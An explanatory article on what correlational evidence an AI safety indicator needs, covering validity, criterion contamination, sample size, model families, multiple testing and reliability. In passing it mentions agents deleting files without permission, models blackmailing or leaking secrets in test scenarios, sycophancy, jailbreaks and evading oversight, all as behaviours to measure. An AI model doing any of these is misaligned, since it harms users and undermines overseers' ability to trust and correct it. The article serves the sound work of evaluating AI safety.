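# What correlational evidence to require before trusting an AI safety indicator

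## What does it mean for a safety indicator to predict failure?

A safety indicator is a measurement used to forecast whether an AI system will fail or misbehave later, or in a setting the measurement did not cover. It can be a benchmark score, a quantity read from inside the model, or an alarm from software that monitors the model as it works. Developers need such forecasts because they have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has seen what it does with a million users. The failure that the indicator should forecast, measured separately, is called the criterion. The vocabulary comes largely from psychologists, who have faced the same problem for most of a century in admission tests, pilot selection and clinical screening.

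In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a lab has scored 20 language models on a set of test scenarios. Each model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it breaks a rule in its instructions. The lab also knows each model's misbehaviour rate, which is the percentage of working sessions in which the model did something forbidden, such as deleting files without permission. Across the 20 models, the two numbers correlate at 0.7. The lab now wants to hold back any new model whose score exceeds some cut-off, but it can't tell from the correlation alone whether that is a good idea.

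The lab's score is a behavioural evaluation, in which someone gives the model tasks and grades what it does. A real example is HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests used in the public leaderboard HELM Safety. A model scores well on it by declining the requests. An internal measurement uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to estimate from activations, say, the probability that an answer is deceptive. A monitoring signal comes from the system while it is in use. For example, a second model might read an agent's actions and give each session a suspicion score. The average score over the first week of a limited release then serves as a forecast for the following months.

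An indicator's label is a poor guide to what it could forecast. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) start from the view that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, they tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how 81 models answered HarmBench, and found that it could not. Their best statistical model with one underlying ability predicted held-out answers with an error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 in a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests buried in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score can therefore refuse quite different things, and only some of those things may matter for the failure that a lab fears. On three other datasets on the leaderboard, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass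 rates between 92% and 94%, which leaves very little variation to correlate with anything.

### What a correlation of 0.7 amounts to

Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For each AI model, take the distance of its score *x* from the average score and the distance of its misbehaviour rate *y* from the average rate. Multiply the two distances, add up the products over all the models, and divide by a term that removes the units:

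$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Spearman's correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, so it depends only on how the two quantities order the models.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ widely in small samples. Five models with scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and misbehaviour rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 per cent have a Spearman correlation of 1, because the order is perfect, but a Pearson correlation of 0.8, because the last model's rate is far above the line through the other four. It is more dangerous when Pearson's is the higher of the two. Four models with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and rates of 3, 1, 1 and 3 per cent have a Pearson correlation of zero. Adding a fifth model with a score of 100 and a rate of 12 per cent raises Pearson's *r* to 0.93 but Spearman's only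 to 0.53. If one of the lab's 20 models is notorious for misbehaving, the lab should compute both coefficients and look at the plot.

Psychologists call the correlation between an indicator and its criterion a validity coefficient. Its square is the share of the criterion's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that a straight-line forecast from the indicator accounts for. Here *r* = 0.7, so that share is 0.49, or about half. The typical forecast error shrinks by only 29%, to $\sqrt{1-0.49} \approx 0.71$ of what the lab would get by guessing the average rate for every model. With roughly bell-shaped data, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models misbehaves more about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

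A validity coefficient of 0.7 is very good by the standards of human testing, where employment tests typically reach around 0.35. *Psychology 405*, Revelle's (2025) course slides on psychological measurement, uses the wartime selection of American pilots to show that even 0.45 makes a practical difference to who passes. So a coefficient of 0.7 means either that the indicator is unusually good or that something in the study has inflated the result.

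A coefficient measured for one indicator also can't be assumed to hold for another with the same name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between the model rankings that 56 benchmarks produce. Benchmarks that share a capability label tend to agree, but among safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations are often near zero or negative. If two refusal benchmarks are uncorrelated with each other, both can correlate at 0.7 with the same criterion only if together they account for 98% of its variance (0.49 plus 0.49), which is unrealistic for a count of misbehaviour. At least one of them must therefore predict the criterion less well than the lab's score does. The researchers do not take the low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since a concept like safety may have several dimensions. But a lab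 that replaces one refusal benchmark with another has to start its validation again.

### Forecasts and snapshots

The lab's 0.7 could come from either of two different studies, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. In the first, the lab scored the 20 models in January, released them, and counted misbehaviour from February to July. This study estimates predictive validity, which is how well an indicator forecasts a criterion measured later. In the second, the lab ran the test scenarios and reviewed working sessions in the same week. This study estimates concurrent validity, which is how well an indicator agrees with a criterion measured at the same time.

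The main professional reference on this question is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition drops the phrase "predictive validity" and refers instead to evidence from relations between test scores and a criterion, because it treats validity as a single concept with several sources of support. It also treats validity as a property of an interpretation for a particular use. On this view, the lab can say that its score supports forecasts of forbidden actions in working sessions, for models like the 20, but not that the score "is valid", and it needs separate evidence for any other use.

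For a claim that a test predicts an outcome, AERA, APA and NCME ask for a good deal more than a coefficient:

- The criterion must be operationally distinct from the test, and the study should report how reliable the criterion is, how well it represents the outcome of interest and what irrelevant influences could bias it.
- The study should describe its sample and the conditions of data collection in enough detail for a reader to judge whether the result carries over to their own situation.
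- If a certain score is supposed to predict adequate or inadequate performance, the study should show what levels of performance go with what scores.
- Coefficients need a measure of their uncertainty, and any statistical correction has to appear next to the uncorrected figure.

The demand for levels of performance is most relevant to a release rule. A correlation has no units, so if all 20 models misbehaved ten times as often, *r* would stay at 0.7, but the lab's cut-off would let through ten times as much harm. A regression equation keeps the missing information by converting a score into an expected misbehaviour rate. The Standards also warn against studies built on extreme groups. A lab that compares its five worst models with its five best will find a large difference but learn little about the models in between, which are the ones it will argue over. Buros, a centre that reviews published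 tests, similarly advises test buyers to ask how accurate the predictions are for people who score near the cut-off.

AERA, APA and NCME consider concurrent studies appropriate for diagnosis and for checking a new measure against an accepted one. For forecasting, they note that a predictive study preserves the time gap and other features of the practical situation. The 1974 edition of their standards said more bluntly that concurrent validity "reflects only the status quo at a particular time". Revelle points out that a concurrent study assumes that whatever correlates now will also predict later.

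That assumption can fail for AI systems in several ways. Developers update models, change their instructions and give them new tools, and users find new ways to make them misbehave. A test and a review in the same week may also share conditions that will not last, such as tool settings or an environment that the model can recognise as a test. The validation sample can be unrepresentative too. Employers often validate a test on current staff, who are more alike and more competent than the applicants because the employer has already rejected the weaker ones. A lab that validates its score on models it has already released has the same problem, because the sample excludes the models that worried the lab most.

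A predictive study is slow, and its results tend to be humbling. Revelle describes one from the late 1940s, in which psychologists assessed people entering graduate training in clinical psychology. They spent a week on each group of four trainees, using interviews, role play and tests. Two years later the researchers collected the criteria: whether each trainee had failed or stayed on, and ratings of their skill in diagnosis, therapy and research. A cheap battery of written tests could predict such criteria with a combined correlation of around 0.50. The interviews, which many of the professionals trusted greatly, tended to make the predictions worse. The researchers could not have learned this from how well the assessors agreed with each other during that week.

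### What makes a criterion usable

In outlining how the Peace Corps selected volunteers, Revelle lists psychological tests and two rounds of peer and staff ratings, then asks, "But what was the criterion?" The same question applies to much of safety evaluation. A usable criterion is measured independently of the indicator, comes after it, and is either the harm itself or something close to it.

Studies usually compromise on closeness to harm, because serious harm is rare and hard to observe. A lab that fears the theft of customer data will not wait for 20 thefts, so it counts a precursor, such as unauthorised file access, and must then argue that this leads to theft. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses misbehaviour rates in real use after release, which are measured later than the indicator and are fairly close to harm. A score on a second benchmark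 meets neither condition. A study showing that a probe's output correlates with such a score relates two indicators, without testing whether either predicts harm.

Estimating harm from a test score requires further information, including how often users make the requests being tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often real users make that request. Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate was 2.2% on self-harm and 4.9% on hate and toxicity, and hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a public collection of real conversations. The estimated exposure to bad answers is therefore about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. One bad answer about self-harm could matter more than a hundred insults, but the calculation does not account for severity.

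The outcomes also need to be measured independently of the indicator. If the reviewers who judge the working sessions know each model's score, they will look harder at the high scorers and find more misbehavior, which makes the indicator look better than it is. Acting on the scores has the opposite effect. If a lab puts its high-scoring models under tight supervision, they will misbehave less, and a good indicator will look useless. The cleanest design is to record the scores, keep them from the reviewers, and not change how the models are treated until the outcomes are in. No lab should do this with a dangerous model, so the validation has to happen where mistakes do little harm.

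### When one source produces both numbers

The worst breach of independence is criterion contamination, a term psychologists have used since the 1940s. It occurs when the criterion derives partly from the same information as the predictor, so the correlation between them partly reflects that shared information.

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect while holding nearly everything else constant. Each of 110 people had two interviews, one about the diagnostic symptoms of depression and one about their life history. Language models read the transcripts and predicted the depression score, which came from the diagnostic interview. Predictions from that interview were near-perfect, while those from the life history interview were less accurate but still strong for psychology. Both sets of predictions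 correlated at about 0.54 with a separate questionnaire that the participants had filled in themselves, so the diagnostic interview gave no advantage when the criterion came from another source.

They interpret the first kind of study as measuring reliability, the agreement of a second rater with the first, and only the second kind as measuring validity. They put typical reliability figures at 0.70 to 0.90, and consider anything above 0.30 respectable when the predictor and criterion are measured by different methods. The lab's 0.7 falls in the range for reliability, which doesn't prove anything but is a reason to ask where the misbehaviour rates came from. If the lab wrote 600 scenarios and used half to calculate the score and half to calculate the "misbehaviour rate", then the 0.7 is the reliability of its own test.

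A shared grader does similar damage even when the material differs. Labs often use a language model as a judge of other models' outputs, and such judges have favourites. In experiments for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge passes a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Suppose one judge grades both the test scenarios and the working sessions, and is lenient towards some of the 20 models. The leniency enters both numbers. If the two behaviours are really unrelated, each with variance 1 across models, and the leniency has variance *v*, the correlation comes out at

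$$r = \frac{v}{1+v}$$

If the shared judge's leniency varies as much as the behaviour itself (*v* = 1), it produces a correlation of 0.5 even when there is no underlying relationship. A correlation of 0.7 would require a variance of 2.3, which is large, so a shared judge probably could not account for the lab's whole result, though it could account for a good part of it.

The real case closest to the lab's is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras gave the models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 samples of their writing. Three language models rated all the samples, and 151 people rated a subset. For responsiveness, roughly how far a model engages with and adapts to the user, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings and at 0.18 with the people's. The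 people and the language models agreed reasonably well (0.59). A developer who had used only the language models' ratings would have reported a respectable correlation. The effect remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the answers.

With only 25 models, this evidence is weak. The interval around the 0.18 runs from −0.21 to 0.46, the difference between the two correlations rests on a single test with *p* = 0.04, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. The evidence that the questionnaire fails overall looks stronger. Its results were highly consistent from one run to the next, but their average correlation with human ratings across five traits was 0.09. For caution, the trait on which human raters were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average for caution, while people who read its output rated it almost two standard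 deviations above average.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that, under the right conditions, questionnaires about a specific behaviour predict what a model does considerably better than broad personality inventories. It recommends running the behavioural test in a separate session, and warns that replacing behavioural tests with self-report could lead to misleading safety certificates.

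Using separate sources for the indicator and the criterion removes this problem but not others. For instance, hard tasks can raise both numbers even when no grader is involved.

### How far current practice is from this

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and coded what each one measures and how. Their counts, which they describe as indicative, suggest that few of these tests were ready for use as forecasts:

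| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Use fixed, predefined data | 186 | 89% |
| Test isolated single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

A benchmark of known risks can still predict new failures if they tend to occur in the same models as old ones, but somebody would have to test this against failures that the benchmark's designers had not thought of. Pass/fail rates also don't measure severity. A rude reply and working instructions for a weapon each count as one failure, so a model's score can improve while its expected harm goes up. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their grades. Yu and colleagues also find that the "true" value behind a score is typically the verdict of an automated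 labeller or a language-model judge, with no calibration against real-world outcomes. They cite MEDFAIR, which ties fairness measures to established clinical ones, as a notable exception.

Often nobody knows how good the graders are, either. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share in the whole literature could be lower. There may be no indicator to validate for the worst outcomes. An analysis that Caban cites sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities they test and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

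The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest official assessment, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report attributes this gap to benchmarks that do not measure what they are supposed to, differences between test conditions and real use, and the variety of ways a system can fail. In one of its examples, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. On a plot with the indicator (benchmark score) on the horizontal axis and the criterion (error rate) on the vertical axis, each model would move almost straight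 up. In a second example, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

Both examples show tests missing real failures. Neither includes a validity coefficient, so they show that the gap exists but not how large it is. A benchmark that missed the warm models' failures could still rank most other models correctly. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests.

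## How many cases are needed, and how precise must the measurements be?

The lab's correlation of 0.7 comes from 20 models, and another 20 would have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses how different: it is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. Correlations need an extra step, because *r* cannot exceed 1 and its errors are therefore lopsided when it is high. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that removes most of the lopsidedness:

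$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.7, *z* is 0.867, and with 20 models its standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval from 0.392 to 1.343, which corresponds to correlations of 0.37 and 0.87. The score accounts for 14% of the variance in misbehaviour at the bottom of this range and 76% at the top. The lab would have good evidence of some relationship if its 20 models were independent cases, which they aren't, but even then it couldn't tell a mediocre indicator from an excellent one. Narrowing the interval to roughly ±0.1 would take about 100 models.

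A small study is just as bad at ruling out a relationship. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents. They calculated that with 18 models, a true correlation had to be at least 0.62 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a true correlation of 0.4, the chance was about 35%.

Psychologists often quote 250 as the number of cases a correlation needs. The figure comes from *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013), which opens with a case much like the lab's. In an online study, the correlation between two questionnaire scales, "hope of power" and "fear of losing control", was 0.69 after 20 participants and highly significant. By the 274th participant it had fallen to 0.26. To find out when this drift stops, Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated a large population with a known correlation,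 drew 100,000 samples from it, and recalculated *r* as they added each new case to a sample. They then looked for the point after which *r* stayed within a set distance of the true value.

The figure of 250 cases assumes a true correlation of about 0.2, which is typical of personality research, a tolerance of ±0.10, and a requirement that the estimate has settled within that tolerance in 80% of samples. Larger correlations settle with fewer cases. If the true correlation is 0.7, the same tolerance requires 65 cases for 80% of samples to settle, or 129 for 95%. With 20 cases, the lab can at best be 80% confident that its estimate will stay within ±0.20 of the true value.

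A misplaced parenthesis in the original simulation put the tolerance on the ordinary scale of *r* instead of Fisher's *z* scale, as described in the paper. Schönbrodt posted corrected code in *corEvol* under the name nicebread. On the *z* scale, about 260 cases are needed whatever the true correlation, because a move from 0.70 to 0.75 is about as large there as a move from 0 to 0.1. Schönbrodt argues in the correction for keeping the ordinary scale, so the published figures stand. On that scale, a lab that wants to estimate a correlation of 0.7 to within 0.1 needs roughly 65 to 130 models, so 250 is not a universal requirement. However, the simulation assumes that every case is independent.

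### Models come in families

Several of the lab's 20 models may be fine-tuned versions of one base model. Others come from the same developer, so they share much of their training data, their safety training and the developer's view of what a model should refuse. If one model in such a group misbehaves a lot, the others probably do too, so the fourth model from a group adds less information than the first.

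Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. The variance of an average of *n* independent measurements is σ²/*n*. If the measurements come in groups of *m*, and two members of the same group correlate at ρ (the intraclass correlation), each measurement also shares variation with its *m* − 1 siblings. The variance of the average then grows by a factor called the design effect, and dividing *n* by this factor gives the effective sample size:

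$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Suppose the lab's 20 models come from five families of four, with ρ = 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones. With seven cases, Fisher's formula gives a range of −0.1 to 0.95 for the true correlation, so the lab can no longer rule out zero.

Wang and colleagues found that a correlation based on seven models can be misleading. On their first seven models, a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour seemed to trade off against one that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

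The formula is exact for averages of equal-sized groups but only a guide for correlations, where the loss of precision depends on whether siblings resemble each other in *both* quantities. If score and misbehaviour rate each have an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the variance of *r* grows by a factor of roughly 1 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.08, which leaves the equivalent of nine or ten independent cases and an interval of about 0.10 to 0.93. If siblings are alike in their scores but not in their misbehaviour, the lab loses almost no precision. More generally, the effective sample size depends on what is being estimated as well as on the dataset. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows of text taken from whole documents were worth about 217 independent cases for estimating the median of a score and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile.

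Adding more models from the same family soon stops helping. As a family grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, so five families with ρ = 0.6 can't count as more than about 8.3 independent cases, however many models each contains. The lab should therefore look for new families. Asking the same model again is even less useful. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models each judge a set of answers ten times. Repeated judgments of the same answer correlated at between 0.50 and 0.93 on the main part of their data, so ten of them carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repetition can reduce noise in a model's score, but Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that it doesn't add independent respondents.

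Even a weak correlation between responses to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each prompt has many responses. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth, in 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models. The responses came from only 350 prompts, which Keough reused for every model under three sets of instructions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, and with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15. The 8,830 responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of roughly 2.3. Keough disclosed this but did not reissue the intervals, and showed that the main difference between model generations holds when the prompt is the unit of analysis. For a question about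 language models in general, the study has at most eight cases, all from one developer.

The correction is sometimes small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four models' research proposals. Allowing for shared context widened its intervals by 11% to 27% and did not change the ranking of the models.

A lab can resample whole families instead of assuming a value for ρ. It draws families at random with replacement, recomputes the correlation each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Wang and colleagues did this with developers, and the study of 56 benchmarks did it with model families. The audit's largest result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, the test of harmful agent tasks, and safety under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals. It covered 19 models and adjusted for their general knowledge. Fisher's formula would give an interval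 of about 0.4 to 0.9, whereas resampling the eight developers gave 0.17 to 0.97. The resampled interval leaves out two models that failed to complete AgentHarm, and giving both a high safety score moved its lower end to −0.22.

Five families are too few for resampling. There are only 126 different ways to draw five families from five with replacement, and many of those draws contain only two or three different families. Languages also descend from common ancestors, so linguists sometimes estimate separate correlations between and within families. *Computational Typology* (2025) reports a clearly positive correlation between two grammatical features across language families, but its model left unclear whether the features were also correlated within families. A lab with the same result would have an indicator that separates developers, but no evidence that it can separate one developer's models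 from each other.

### The best of many tries

Suppose the lab tried 27 indicators instead of one, none of them related to misbehaviour, and reported the one with the strongest correlation. With 20 independent models, a correlation beyond ±0.44 is significant at the usual 5% level, so each useless indicator has a 5% chance of appearing significant. The chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. The strongest correlation averages about 0.5 in absolute value.

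Meta privately tested 27 Llama 4 variants on a public leaderboard before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). A team developing a safety indicator could easily test more candidates than that. If it works with probes, it can fit one at every layer, on several training sets and with several ways of averaging over the text, and have hundreds of candidates in an afternoon.

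Choosing among similar candidates requires less extra evidence than choosing among independent ones. Two probes on neighbouring layers, for example, give nearly the same readings. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen calculated, choosing the best of 27 related variants required as much extra evidence as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity must be measured on the score used for choosing. In one family of fine-tuned models, the variants' results correlated at 0.90 when all test questions were pooled, but at only 0.46 on the average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the random variation in that average, and the variants' results were less similar on it. A team that chose by the average but assumed a correlation of 0.90 would have corrected too little for the number of variants it compared.

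The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tries. For 27 tries on 20 independent models, this raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.44 to about 0.65, so the lab's 0.7 passes. A correlation of 0.7 would fail after about 85 tries, and with an effective sample of seven it would not be significant even if the lab had tried only one indicator. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, uses a less conservative version called Holm–Bonferroni, which tests the strongest result first and relaxes the threshold after each result that passes. Keough used a method that limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones. All of these methods need a complete count of the tries, including any that someone abandoned after a quick look at a plot.

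Correcting for multiple tests helps avoid mistaking a useless indicator for a useful one, but it doesn't correct the size of the winning correlation, which is probably too high even when the relationship is real. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* demonstrates this by drawing small samples from 10,000 cases with a correlation of 0.3. The significant correlations in those samples were much higher than 0.3. With 20 cases they have to be, because no correlation under 0.44 is significant.

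New data solves both problems. The lab picks its indicator and cut-off on one set of models, writes them down, and tests them once on models that played no part in the choice. The test models should come from different families, so that none is closely related to the models used to tune the indicator. Twenty models in five families are hardly enough to split, so in practice the lab would have to wait for the next round of releases. That is slow, but it also tests whether the indicator can predict results for models that had not been released when the lab chose it.

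### Counting failures rather than cases

The lab could get far more cases by validating its monitor on working sessions instead of models. But if only five of ten thousand sessions contain a forbidden action, everything the lab learns about how the monitor responds to failure comes from those five.

The standard error of the difference between the average suspicion score of failed sessions and that of clean ones is

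$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}}$$

where *k* is the number of failures, *n* the number of sessions and σ the spread of scores within each group. With five failures in 1,000 sessions this comes to 0.448σ. With five failures in 10,000 sessions it is 0.447σ, so 9,000 extra clean sessions have bought nothing. Five more failures would bring it down to 0.32σ. The failure rate itself behaves in the same way, with a relative error of about 1/√*k*. Four failures pin it down only to within a factor of two or so, and an error of 10% takes a hundred.

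Keough's check on the automated grader included too few sycophantic responses to measure the grader's detection rate precisely. Five people rated 73 responses, and by their consensus nine were sycophantic. The grader caught six of the nine, a detection rate of 67%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 30% to 93%. The grader could therefore miss most sycophantic responses or catch nearly all of them. Keough reports the agreement between grader and people as 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with an interval of 0.42 to 1.00, and attributes the width of that interval to the small number of positives.

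When there are no failures at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the lab can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a million sessions a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the lab needs 30,000 sessions without a failure. The same calculation applies to false alarms. Keough's grader raised none on the 64 responses that people considered fine, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

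The sessions also have to be independent, and test sessions rarely are. In a pilot for *ClawsBench*, repeated trials of the same task correlated at 0.48. If the lab's 1,000 clean sessions were 20 runs of each of 50 tasks with a similar correlation, the design effect would be about 10, and the limit would rise from 0.3% to about 3%. The lab can't estimate the correlation from its own sessions, because they all had the same result, so it has to use an estimate from tests in which something did go wrong.

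### Noise in the measurements

Rare failures also make the criterion noisy. Suppose the lab reviews 100 sessions per model, the average misbehaviour rate is 5%, and the models' true rates differ with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Chance then adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points to each observed rate. The share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between models is 3²/(3² + 2.2²), or about 0.65. Psychologists call this share the reliability of the measurement. With 1,000 sessions per model, the reliability would be about 0.95.

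Random noise adds to the variance of a measurement but not to its covariance with anything else, so it pulls correlations towards zero. This is called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

If the true correlation is 0.6, and the indicator and criterion have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the lab will see a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38 on average. Noise also raises the number of cases needed. *Progression in training volume and perceived psychological and physiological training distress*, a study of student athletes, bases its sample size on simulations by Kretzschmar and Gignac. In those simulations, when the true correlation was 0.2, estimates of the noise-free value stabilised at 220 cases with perfect measurement, but needed at least 490 with a reliability of 0.7.

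Averaging over more questions makes a test more reliable. If a test has reliability *R*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long as *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). Making a test with a reliability of 0.5 four times as long raises its reliability to 0.8, provided that the new questions are as good as the old ones.

A reliability estimate covers only what varied between measurements. Wang and colleagues checked how well scores from random halves of each test's questions agreed, and estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96 for nearly all the tests. The exception was whether a model blackmails someone or leaks secrets in a fictional scenario, which may be the criterion developers care about most. That test had only two scenarios, and its reliability was 0.70. They ran each model only once, so none of these estimates show how much scores would change on a second run.

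In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied automated interpretability, a way of measuring a model's internals, and varied much more than the questions. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another language model scores the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Researchers use these scores to compare sparse autoencoders and to choose which features to watch.

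They recomputed four common scores for features from two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, while changing one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. In simulation, a model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words are the right ones. Purity measures whether strong activation is exclusive to the concept. The table gives the intraclass correlations, which here measure the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

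| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

By the paper's convention, reliability under 0.5 is poor. The row for the draw of examples is the most damaging, because a feature's score should not depend on which passages happened to be drawn. Detection, the most stable score overall, has a reliability of only 0.18 there on Pythia. Even against a perfectly measured criterion, an indicator that noisy could not be expected to correlate above √0.18, or 0.42. Averaging over ten draws would raise its reliability to about 0.68. Averaging wouldn't help simulation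 or purity, which show no sign of a stable signal.

Scores may differ between collections of text because a feature really is specific to computer code or encyclopaedia articles, but they also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Averaging over all features hid this disagreement. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, while the lists of the ten best features from different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. A team that picked its ten features to monitor from one draw would have picked mostly different ones from another. The experiments used a single scoring model and one layer of each language model, so other set-ups may do better. Van der Ben and colleagues tested the reliability of the scores but not their validity.

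Dividing the observed correlation by √(rel_x rel_y) corrects for attenuation and turns 0.38 back into 0.6, but it enlarges the error along with the estimate. With 20 independent models, the interval around 0.38 runs from −0.07 to 0.70, and the corrected interval runs from −0.12 to 1.11, which includes impossible values. If the lab has underestimated its reliabilities, the corrected figure is too high. If one grader produced both measurements, part of the 0.38 is shared error, and the correction magnifies that too. Above all, the 0.6 describes a noise-free indicator that the lab doesn't have. Correcting only for noise in the criterion gives 0.42, which is easier to defend because the lab wants to forecast actual misbehaviour, not its own noisy count of it.

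### Comparing only frontier models

A correlation also depends on how much the cases differ. Developers mostly want to know about frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, and these tend to resemble each other. Suppose the lab's 0.7 holds across models of all kinds, and frontier models have scores with a fraction *u* of the overall standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among frontier models is

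$$r_u=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With half the spread (*u* = 0.5), the correlation drops from 0.7 to 0.44, an effect psychologists call range restriction. With twice the spread, which the lab could get by adding some very old and very small models, it rises from 0.7 to 0.89. The line through the data and the typical forecast error are the same in all three cases.

A test that is too easy has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak safety with a single kind of jailbreak prompt, and half of the 22 models refused every request. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.50 with AgentHarm. Averaging over three kinds of prompt separated the models at the top and raised the correlation to 0.72. The safety datasets on which nearly every model passes nearly every item are an extreme case of this problem.

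Restricting the range of models also reduces reliability. If a score has a reliability of 0.8 across all models, and the true differences shrink by half among frontier models while the noise stays the same, the reliability there is 0.5. A lab therefore can't apply a reliability from a broad leaderboard to a comparison of five closely matched models.

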